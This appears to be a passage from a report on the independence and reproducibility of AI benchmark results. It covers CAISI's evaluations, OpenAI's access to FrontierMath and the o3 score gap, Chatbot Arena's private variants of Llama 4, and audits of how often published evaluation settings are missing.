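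If a government publishes only the evaluations it likes, readers can't correct for the missing results, just as they can't when a vendor publishes only its best benchmarks. CAISI's commitment to a fixed list of tests protects against selection within one evaluation. To protect against selection between evaluations, CAISI would also have to commit to publishing every evaluation, whatever the outcome.

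A second government can provide some protection. In July the UK AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot, on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But both agencies put their names to the same runs, so neither independently reproduced the other's results. They tested K3 before Moonshot had published the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few tests. Their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability is less certain than those for other models because it is based only on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. ExploitBench scores also vary between the agencies' reports, with GLM-5.2 scoring 24% in the joint assessment and 21.4% in the one that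 CAISI had completed two weeks earlier.

V4 Pro's weights and seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks are public, so an evaluator in another country with enough hardware could rerun those tests, including the hacking exercises. The ARC Prize Foundation could check the ARC-AGI-2 score because it owns the puzzles. The 16-point gap on PortBench is the only large difference that nobody can verify without CAISI's help.

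## FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena: when the vendor has a hand in the independent test

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but OpenAI was much more directly involved in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. When OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, it had paid for the problems, owned them and could read most of the solutions.

FrontierMath consists of several hundred unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. The model can reason and run Python code before submitting its answer as a short program, which software checks against the official answer. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, contains research mathematics problems.

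### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%

OpenAI previewed its model o3 on 20 December 2024. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that "in aggressive test-time compute settings" o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath. Test-time compute is the computing a model does while it answers, so in these settings o3 could work on each problem for a long time. Most rivals scored about 2%.

OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that two smaller OpenAI models did better in the same tests, the new o4-mini (15–19%) and the older o3-mini. A buyer who trusted the December figure could have paid more for a model that was worse at this kind of mathematics.

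Chance doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI apparently used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25 × 0.75/180 + 0.10 × 0.90/290) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points,

and the 15-point gap is about four times as large. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing or different problems. OpenAI has since confirmed that the released o3 was also a different model from the one it previewed.

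The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set kept all the old problems. The released o3 solved about 29 of the 290. Suppose OpenAI's 180 included all 29, plus the ten problems that Epoch AI had made public and left out of its count, and suppose o3 would have solved those ten too. It would then have scored 39/180, or 22%, which is still below 25%. If the easy problems were spread more evenly, its score would be much closer to 10%.

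The ARC Prize Foundation tested both versions of o3 on the same 100 semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles, so its results show the effect of changing only the model and the amount of computing. ARC Prize published the December figures in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and the April figures in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score (%) |
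|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Standard compute limit | 75.7 |
| Preview, December 2024 | 172 times as much compute | 87.5 |
| Released, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41 |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53 |

The released model returned no answer to seven puzzles at medium effort. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored more than 15 points below the lower of the preview's two results. OpenAI told ARC Prize that customers couldn't get the preview's level of computing, and that the preview had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model wasn't directly trained on it. Some of the drop may therefore come from this difference in training.

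Differences in computing are probably the main reason for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's FrontierMath scores. BusinessGhana pointed out that OpenAI's December results included a lower bound that matches Epoch AI's 10%. If that lower bound came from the preview model with less computing, the change of model explains little of the gap. Extra attempts can also raise scores. Epoch AI later found that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one try, and 46% when only one of 32 tries had to succeed. Epoch AI's token limit may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to 1 million tokens, because models kept running out, so o3 presumably had about 100,000.

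OpenAI said it had optimised the released model for practical use and speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). That is reasonable for a product, and the 25% score may well have been accurate for the preview. But nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce it, because the model and settings behind it were never publicly available.

### What OpenAI owned, and when the public learned of it

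Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its main funder, OpenAI. Epoch had asked OpenAI before the launch for permission to disclose the funding, but got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. On the day of that announcement, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support but didn't mention that OpenAI could read the problems.

In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided even email to keep the problems secret. Many people had assumed that no AI company would see the problems. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

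Epoch AI apologised in the comments below the post. Its contract had barred it from revealing who the funder was or that the funder had access to the data, and it said it should have negotiated harder. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several readers wanted that promise in writing. A contributing mathematician replied that a written promise would hardly be more reassuring, since nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

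Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could read every problem statement and all but 50 of the solutions, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore did not have the same access.

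The 50-problem holdout set was still unfinished, so Epoch AI could not have used it to check the December score. Its lead mathematician said at the time that he personally believed the 25% score, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would also own the statements of the holdout problems. A company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them.

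A vendor with such access could train on the solutions, but it can also benefit less directly, by testing many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keeping whatever raises the score. This gradually fits the model to the benchmark, even if none of the problems enter the training data. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Some forum readers also thought OpenAI had had too little time to do so, because the problems were only a few months old.

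### Did OpenAI's models do better on the problems it had seen?

The holdout set now makes it possible to check whether OpenAI has an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with results on the rest. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has access to all 290 problem statements but not to the solutions for 53 of them. In Tier 4, Epoch AI withholds both the statements and solutions of 20 problems.

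| Problems | GPT-5.4 Pro, solutions available to OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The model did better on the available problems than on the held-out ones in Tiers 1–3, but much worse in Tier 4, where it solved 7 of the 28 available problems and 11 of the 20 held-out ones. Epoch AI found neither difference significant. For Tier 4, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Similarly, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were held out. If access made no difference, the expected number would be about three.

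These results are evidence against a large leak, but a moderate one could easily go undetected. The standard error of the difference in Tiers 1–3 is 7.5 points, so access would have to raise the score by about 21 points for this comparison to detect it 80% of the time. The held-out problems might also be harder or easier than the others. Running a rival's model on both groups would help show whether they differ in difficulty, because no rival has seen either.

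None of this applies directly to the o3 preview, which OpenAI tested by itself before the holdout set existed.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Many of the FrontierMath problems turned out to have errors, though most of the attention had gone to who could see the answers. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total rose after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones out of 350, or 42%. Epoch AI puts the error rate at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4.

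Some errors were already known. In January 2026 Epoch AI discovered that one of the public problems was worded incorrectly, so the grader had marked several models wrong for correctly answering it as written.

If models never got credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on Tiers 1–3 was 57%. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and estimated that less than 70% were within reach of the models available then. It is partly luck that the two 57% figures match exactly, but many of the unsolved problems were probably unsolvable as written. Epoch AI now divides old scores by the share of sound problems when it uses them in its index of model capabilities, which raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 50% to about 88% (50/0.57).

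If the 180 older problems had the same error rate, the same correction would raise o3's 10% to about 18% and OpenAI's 25% to about 44%, so the errors don't explain the gap between the two scores.

They also had little effect on the ranking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on version 2, released on 12 June, but their order remained similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so OpenAI's access didn't keep a competitor from winning.

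The errors probably lasted a year and a half partly because outsiders could read only 12 of the 350 problems. The old wrong answers may still help detect memorisation, because a model that memorised the solutions would reproduce them, and one that solves the problems itself would seldom arrive at them. Epoch AI could count how often OpenAI's models gave those answers and compare that with the count for other vendors' models.

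Scores on version 2 are near 90%, which leaves little room to separate the best models. Epoch AI has moved on to problems that nobody has solved, so no funder can hold the solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so there is no answer key that could contain errors. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem.

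Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions for a related collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Vendors can still help pay for the benchmark, but Epoch AI promises to grant access uniformly and give nobody exclusive rights.

### Chatbot Arena and the 27 versions of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena has no secret problems to protect. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site, later called LMArena, converts the votes into ratings. If model A has rating *R*A and model B has *R*B, the predicted chance that A wins is

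1/(1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points means that visitors prefer A about 64% of the time.

In April 2025 Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417, good for second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. As with o3, the model released to the public was different from the one that earned the score. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it revised its own rules for vendors.

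Later that month, Singh and colleagues' paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that the site's practices favored large vendors. Vendors could test private variants without publishing the results and then release whichever one they liked. The researchers analyzed about two million votes and also asked anonymous models who had built them. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the months before the Llama 4 release. That number is an estimate, because models sometimes name the wrong developer.

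Choosing the best of many scores creates a bias even when every vote is honest. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Their ratings still differ by chance, and the vendor picks the one with the luckiest error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that all 27 are below *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*)^27, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single one is. The median of the highest error is the value at which this equals one half:

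Φ(*x*) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975, so *x* ≈ 1.95.

The average is slightly higher, at 2.0. The best of 27 equally good variants therefore scores about two standard errors above its true value.

The standard error of a Chatbot Arena rating depends on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point in the win rate is worth about 7 rating points. With 3,000 votes, the win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3000, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 6.3 rating points.

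| Equally good variants tested | Average luck of the best one (standard errors) | Rating points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |

A 13-point gain raises the predicted win rate from 50% to about 52%. That can move a model past several closely ranked models, but it can't explain a fall from second place to 32nd. Visitors must have liked one version of Llama 4 more than the other.

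Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small model to Chatbot Arena. The copies ended up 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them. In their simulation, a vendor that tested ten variants and kept the best gained about 100 points. Chance error alone would not produce a gain that large. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants, which is ten times the chance error with 3,000 votes.

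LMArena attacked the simulation on these grounds. Its operators compared it to calling a basketball league unfair because its best shooter scores above the league's average. If the variants truly differ, the vendor is mostly picking a better model, and users benefit when it releases that one. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings and *s* the standard error of each measurement. The share of the winner's lead that is due to luck is then

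*s*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

With *s* = 6.3 and *τ* = 20, luck accounts for about 4 points of a 42-point lead, or 9%. The operators are right that the 100-point figure greatly exaggerates the statistical error. Their defence is weaker when the vendor releases a different model from the one that won, or when the winner is better only at pleasing the site's visitors.

### Votes as training data

The paper's other main complaint was that LMArena showed some vendors' models far more often than others', which gave those vendors more data, because a vendor sees the questions that visitors put to its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%.

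To measure how much such data helps, they trained a small model on three mixtures with different amounts of it. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons against a reference model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. When Arena data made up 30% of the mixture, it won 42.7%, and at 70% it won 49.9%. Its results on a general knowledge test did not improve, which suggests it had learned what Arena visitors ask and like. LMArena objected that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same training would raise a rating based on human votes.

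Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a vendor whose models LMArena ranks, and LMArena was defending the ranking that made it famous.

The paper recommended a limit on private variants, such as three per vendor, and a ban on withdrawing scores. According to the table above, a limit of three would reduce the points that the best variant gains by luck from 13 to 5. LMArena refused to publish scores for unreleased models because the public can't test them. It said any vendor could submit more variants, and it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit fewer. But it agreed to change how it selects models for comparison.

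A simpler remedy is to use one set of votes to choose the variant and another to rate it, so that luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second. Adding new votes to the old ones reduces the bias more slowly. If the winner's 3,000 original votes stay in the calculation and it collects 9,000 more, a quarter of the 13-point bias remains.

### Five questions to ask about an independent test

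It isn't enough to ask whether an evaluator is independent, because the same test can be independent in one respect and not in another.

| Question | FrontierMath | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | OpenAI commissioned the problems | Sponsors at first, later investors and customers, including vendors |
| Who owns the test? | OpenAI owns the 300 original problems | The site's operators |
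| Who has seen it? | OpenAI, but no other vendor | Each vendor sees what visitors ask its own models |
| Who chooses the model version? | OpenAI for the 25%, Epoch AI for the 10% | The vendor |
| Who controls publication? | Epoch AI publishes its own results, but needed permission to name its funder | The site, though vendors could keep private tests secret |

Payment is the most obvious conflict of interest, but it has had little visible effect on the scores. xAI paid Epoch AI to test Grok 4 on FrontierMath and supplied free computing, yet Epoch AI counted most requests that failed because of network errors or timeouts as wrong answers, and the model scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch AI also received money from OpenAI and still published a score of 10% for o3. The clearest distortions in these cases came from the choice of model version. However, scores can't reveal every effect of a conflict,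 because an evaluator that depends on a vendor may drop a test or soften a report without readers ever knowing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. The FrontierMath contract would have broken the disclosure rule because it forbade Epoch AI to name its funder. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR and Epoch AI, which might gain work from such a system.

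*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) goes further and proposes a way to fund assessors without direct payment from the company under test. Each large AI company would pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on AI, or roughly $10–50 million, into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would still depend on the industry as a whole and might be reluctant to embarrass it. This matters less for comparing models, since the non-profit would have no reason to favor one contributor over another.

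A pooled fund would not have prevented the confusion over o3 or Llama 4. For that, an evaluator needs access to the version behind the vendor's claim. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators can only send questions to the model and learn little about it.
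- At the middle level, they also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it.
- At the highest level, they can examine and retrain the whole model.

The lowest level would have been enough to check the 25%, provided OpenAI had supplied the preview model with its full computing budget and kept it available. Charnock and colleagues stress that evaluators need sustained access to the same model to replicate a result, even after the vendor has replaced it. Evaluators are also often short of time. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

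Both 2026 proposals deal mainly with safety, where a vendor usually benefits from a low score because it wants to show, for example, that its model can't help build a weapon. The risk there is that the evaluator lacks the access needed to bring out the model's full abilities. In a sales table the vendor wants a high score, and the risk is that the score comes from a specially tuned version with an unusual budget. Evaluators should therefore insist on the strongest version for safety tests and the version customers can buy for product comparisons. Some vendors also try to influence the other settings, as OpenAI does when it asks evaluators to use Codex.

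Published results are hard to police because vendors can change them quickly and without notice. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. One score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m., and later 83%. Astra's own score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the published version. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. That doesn't explain why a rival's score changed twice after publication, although those changes could have been corrections of honest mistakes. A dated log, like the one Epoch AI keeps for its benchmarks, would show readers what changed and why.

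Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions. METR's agreements gave the companies more control than that, letting Anthropic edit one summary and OpenAI approve another.

Evaluators now disclose more about their income than Epoch AI did in 2024, but usually without amounts. Epoch AI's FrontierMath pages name OpenAI as a funder and xAI as a customer, but give no sums. A forum reader estimated that the original benchmark had cost $400,000 to $2 million. At the end of its o3 analysis, ARC Prize thanks OpenAI for testing credits, also without a figure. LMArena became a company in 2025 and began to sell evaluations to model developers, and in January 2026 it put that business at more than $30 million a year. A total like this doesn't show how much each vendor on the leaderboard pays, which readers would need to know to judge whether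 the evaluator could afford to lose any one of them.

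## Can published results be reproduced? Audits of the public record

To rerun a published test, an outsider has to know which model, questions and settings produced the score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked how often the public record contains that information, using June 2026 data on 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

The results come from a public database described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Volunteers add scores from leaderboards, research papers and evaluation harness logs. They can submit a score even if most of the settings used to produce it are unknown.

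### Two settings that are almost always missing

An entry in the audit is one model's result on one benchmark with one metric. An entry passes the reproducibility check if it gives the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. Entries for agents also have to name the harness and give the steps and limits of the test.

Of 50,461 entries, 48,698 (96.5%) lack at least one of these settings. The token limit is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the agent entries gives the steps or the limits.

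An entry can pass this check without stating the prompt, the hardware or the API provider, so the remaining 3.5% aren't necessarily reproducible either. Leaving out the provider is a serious omission because some providers serve faulty copies of a model. Batzner and colleagues found that more than 98% of the runs in their database are listed without a provider.

Reuel and colleagues also compared vendors with third parties on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. On average, the vendors' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings, and the third parties' entries contained 16.6%. With two settings per pair, 16.6% is about 60 of 360 values, so third parties also left out most of them.

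The audit's zero for vendors is probably too harsh, because vendors do sometimes publish these settings. Anthropic gave a limit of 64,000 tokens for Opus 4.1's GPQA score, and Moonshot gave a token limit for Kimi K2.6. A program that copies scores from a web page can easily miss a setting in a footnote or a separate document. The audit is good evidence that nobody could rerun these tests from the database alone, but weaker evidence about how much vendors disclose elsewhere.

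### How often two parties report the same test

In the database, 98.2% of the 49,865 model and benchmark pairs have results from only one party. This figure is somewhat too high because the database is incomplete. For example, Reuel and colleagues list only the vendor as having reported a FrontierMath score for GPT-5, but Epoch AI had also published one. Epoch AI isn't among the sources that Batzner and colleagues listed in May 2026.

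Second measurements are rare partly because of their cost. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000. The real cost would be far higher, because they assume a base of only 20 output tokens per question, while Opus 4.1 used about 2,900 in Vals AI's GPQA run. Vendor-only results are most common on agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A second measurement would be especially useful on agent benchmarks, because their scores also depend most on how the evaluator sets up the test.

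When several organisations reported a score on the same metric, they often disagreed. In 94 of 181 such cases (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's scale, which is five points for a percentage. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure for the same disagreements, 7.2%, which is a share of all the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter. Most of those pairs apparently have no two scores on the same metric.

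The five-point threshold doesn't account for the size of the test. On a mathematics competition with 30 questions, two runs that differ by two questions exceed it, and that difference can easily be chance. On a set of 1,319 problems, the audit wouldn't flag a four-point gap, which is 53 problems.

Some disagreements may also come from mismatched names. The audit's software has to match different names for the same model, benchmark or metric, such as "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". In samples of 200 names each, it was right for 98.3% of models, 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. If these errors are independent, it gets all three right about 66% of the time. An error can create a false disagreement by treating two benchmarks as one, or hide a real disagreement by splitting one benchmark into two.

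One of the audit's examples may compare different models. It lists Llama 3.2 at 20.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and at 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes.

Readers can do little with such a gap. For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% on the website LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis, a difference of 71 problems. Elsewhere in the paper, the Artificial Analysis score is 99.4%. GPT-5 may have reasoned less in one of the tests, or one score may belong to the larger MATH benchmark from which the 500 problems come, but the database doesn't contain the settings that could explain the difference. A rival model that scored 92% would be about seven points ahead of GPT-5 or about seven points behind, depending on which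 score is used.

### Copied scores that look like confirmation

A buyer who finds the same score in two places may take the second as confirmation of the first. The database's "third party" label is meant to identify results from someone other than the vendor, but it relies on contributors' reports, which nobody verifies. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, 186 have this label.

Some of the sources mainly collect other people's scores. Reuel and colleagues describe LLM Stats as a leaderboard aggregator, and they don't say who measured the 84.7% it lists for GPT-5. If an aggregator copies a vendor's score and a contributor labels it "third party", the vendor and third-party scores will match because they are the same measurement.

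Copies would therefore make the 51.9% disagreement rate too low. If 36 of the 181 groups contained only a vendor's score and a copy of it, all 94 disagreements would come from the other 145 groups, and independent measurements would disagree 65% of the time.

Research papers and technical reports are another likely source of copies, because their tables often mix the writers' own measurements with scores from elsewhere. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, reviewed a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, published between 2020 and 2026:

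| Practice | Reports (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Reran all the models used for comparison in one setup | 8 |
| Took some or all comparison scores from other reports | 22 |
| Included any test by a third party | 8 |

Two language models read each report independently, a third settled their disagreements, and a program checked that every passage the models quoted was in the report. No human has checked the results, though the first two models mostly agreed on these questions. The sample contains no closed models and leaves out open models without a linked paper, which are probably the worst documented.

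Sometimes a vendor has to copy a rival's published score, for example because it can't get access to the model. Copying can even be fairer than rerunning the test with poorly chosen settings. But readers need to know which scores were copied, because a difference in the table may come from the test setups instead of the models. Mistral avoided this problem in its Mistral 7B report by running every comparison model through its own pipeline.

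Copied scores can also remain uncorrected after the original is fixed. When IQuest-Coder's developer corrected the model's score, anyone who had already copied the first number would have had to notice the change and update their copy. Every Eval Ever never deletes a record, but its rules provide for linking a superseded record to the corrected one.

Readers can often detect copying from the decimals. On SWE-bench Verified, scores typically vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the difference between two runs has one of about 2.1. With 500 tasks, a single run can only produce scores 0.2 points apart. The chance that two independent runs of the same model give exactly the same score is then about

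0.2/(2.1 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.04.

A website's score for one model could match the vendor's exactly by coincidence, but the probability of this happening for five models in a row is about one in ten million.

### Comparing the answers one by one

An average can show that two tests differ, but not why. In a well-known early case from 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B had two published scores on what was supposedly the same benchmark, a multiple-choice knowledge test called MMLU. Batzner and colleagues recount that the model scored 63.7 in HELM, Stanford University's evaluation project, and 48.8 in another harness.

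Batzner and colleagues show how much more an evaluator can learn from individual answers than from averages. HELM publishes both. The researchers reran three small open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen of HELM's benchmarks and compared their own score on each question with the official one.

To match the questions, they computed a hash for each one, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes. They found that the two runs of Entity-Matching, a test in which the model decides whether two product listings describe the same item, had no questions in common, even though each had 1,000 questions numbered in the same way.

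Both runs used the same HELM recipe, which draws questions at random with a fixed seed, a starting number that should make the draw repeatable. But a newer version of pandas, a software package for handling tables, ordered the rows differently, so the same seed picked different products. Anyone who matched the two runs' questions by number would have compared answers to different questions.

The largest discrepancy among the matched tests was in Pythia's result on a set of reasoning problems. In the official run, Pythia scored zero because all its recorded answers were blank. HELM ended each answer at the first line break, and every answer began with one. In the rerun, which used different software to run the model, Pythia's answers contained text and earned a low but nonzero score.

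The average alone probably wouldn't have raised suspicion, because a small, old model can plausibly fail at reasoning. A partial fault is even harder to notice. If one in ten answers were blank, a model that would otherwise score 40% would score 36%, which looks like ordinary variation between runs.

The individual scores also help separate faults from chance. Chance changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, whereas blank answers only lower the score. If two runs differ on 14 questions and the same run is better on all 14, the probability of a split that uneven is

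2 × (1/2)¹⁴ ≈ 1/8,000.

Chance does seem to explain the differences on WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, where about 92% of the scores matched for each model. HELM runs this test at temperature 1, so the answers vary. If a model has a probability *p* of getting a question right, two runs agree on that question with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

The chance that two runs agree on a question is 100% if the model always or never gets it right, and 50% if it gets it right half the time. If the model got 16% of the questions right half the time, and always or never got the rest right, the runs would agree on 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 92% of them. Two runs could therefore have the same average score but disagree on 8% of the questions, without anything being wrong.

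Some smaller differences remained unexplained, mostly for Pythia. They could come from the number format of the weights, the way the software splits text into tokens, or several other causes, and the records aren't detailed enough to tell which. The study also covers only three old models on tests where each item is a single question and answer, whereas agents leave much longer and more varied records.

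### What a reproducible record contains

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists what evaluators should keep. The network connects government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, including the American and British institutes. *Best Practice* builds on NIST AI 800-2, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released as an initial public draft in January 2026, and the network was still citing that draft in July.

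A second text from the network, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, deals with what to publish. The table combines the two texts with details that the HELM rerun showed to be necessary:

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim the test should support, and for which users | A test of typical use needs different settings from a test of maximum ability |
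| Model | The exact version, and whether safeguards were on | A name such as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet Latest" doesn't identify a version |
| Provider | The company or software that ran the model, and known limits | A low score may come from a faulty copy |
| Questions | The benchmark's version, any omitted tasks and a hash of each question | The same recipe can select different questions |
| Prompt | The full template, including the system prompt | A rerun with another prompt tests something slightly different |
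| Generation | Temperature, reasoning effort and token limit | More reasoning usually raises the score |
| Scoring | The metric, the grading code, and any AI judge with its instructions | Scores with the same name can measure different things |
| Attempts | Runs per question, how they were combined, and how failures counted | The best of several attempts beats the average |
| Software | The exact version of the test code and of the packages it uses | An update to pandas changed HELM's questions |
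| Logs | Every input and output, including the judge's | Only the logs reveal blank answers |
| Uncertainty | The standard error, and what it covers | Readers may take a tie for a lead |
| Evaluator | Who ran the test, and any ties to the vendor | A copied score may pass for an independent one |

The scoring field may look like a formality, but it can change a comparison. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. If *L* is the model's total error on the text, perplexity is

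*e*^(*L*/*N*),

where *N* is the length of the text. Some programs measure length in tokens and others in words. In Batzner and colleagues' example, Meta's Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.5 per token and 8.8 per word, with exactly the same errors. The older OPT-6.7B has 10.9 and 12.3. Llama's perplexity is therefore 50% lower than OPT's by one definition and only 28% lower by the other, mainly because the two models split words into tokens differently.

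Published results often omit the metric. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a one-page summary that ties each score to its benchmark, metric and prompting method. When they tried to fill one in for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, they could not identify the metric for 6 of 11 benchmarks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected. Without that list, readers can't tell whether a score is the only result or the highest of twenty. The network recommends tuning the settings on 70–80% of the questions and reporting the score on the rest.

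This prevents an evaluator from fitting the settings to the questions used for the final score, but it makes scores on a small benchmark less precise. Of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, about 50 would remain for the final score. At a score of 85%, the standard error of a single run would rise from 2.5 to 5.0 points, and the result would no longer be directly comparable with scores on the full set. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. An evaluator could instead tune the settings on a similar benchmark.

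The guidance mostly leaves out agents and refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft. A record of an agent test also needs the scaffold and its version, the tools, the memory and time limits, and whether the agent had internet access. Every Eval Ever has fields for much of this, but the audit found them almost empty.

Publishing everything would spoil a secret test, and the AAIMES Network accepts that evaluators should withhold some of their questions. Instead, it asks them to describe how they built and checked the questions. Evaluators could also publish hashes of the questions, so that outsiders could confirm, without seeing the questions, that two models had faced the same ones. This works best for long questions, because someone could guess the text of a very short one and check the guess against its hash.

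Reuel and colleagues warn that vendors may present complete documentation as proof of quality, even though an evaluator can fully document a badly designed test.

### When the model is no longer available

The HELM rerun was possible because the weights of all three models are public. Even so, the researchers had to study HELM's old code and files to work out that the official Pythia run had gone through the provider Together AI, and they couldn't restore that provider's old software.

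Outsiders can rerun a closed model only while the vendor keeps it available. A vendor or provider can also change the model or its software while keeping the name, and then a rerun tests something different. If the new score is lower, the original may have been wrong or the model may have changed, and outsiders can't tell which from the score alone.

Saved answers preserve part of the evidence, so an evaluator can still correct a faulty answer key, regrade the answers, look for cheating and compare them question by question with a new model's. This is another reason to keep the full logs and not just the percentage scores.

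Once a model is retired, the evaluator can't find out how it would have done with a better scaffold, a larger budget or new questions. If only one run exists, the evaluator also can't tell how much the model's scores vary between runs. If an AI judge is retired, the evaluator can't use it to grade new answers by the same standard as the old ones.

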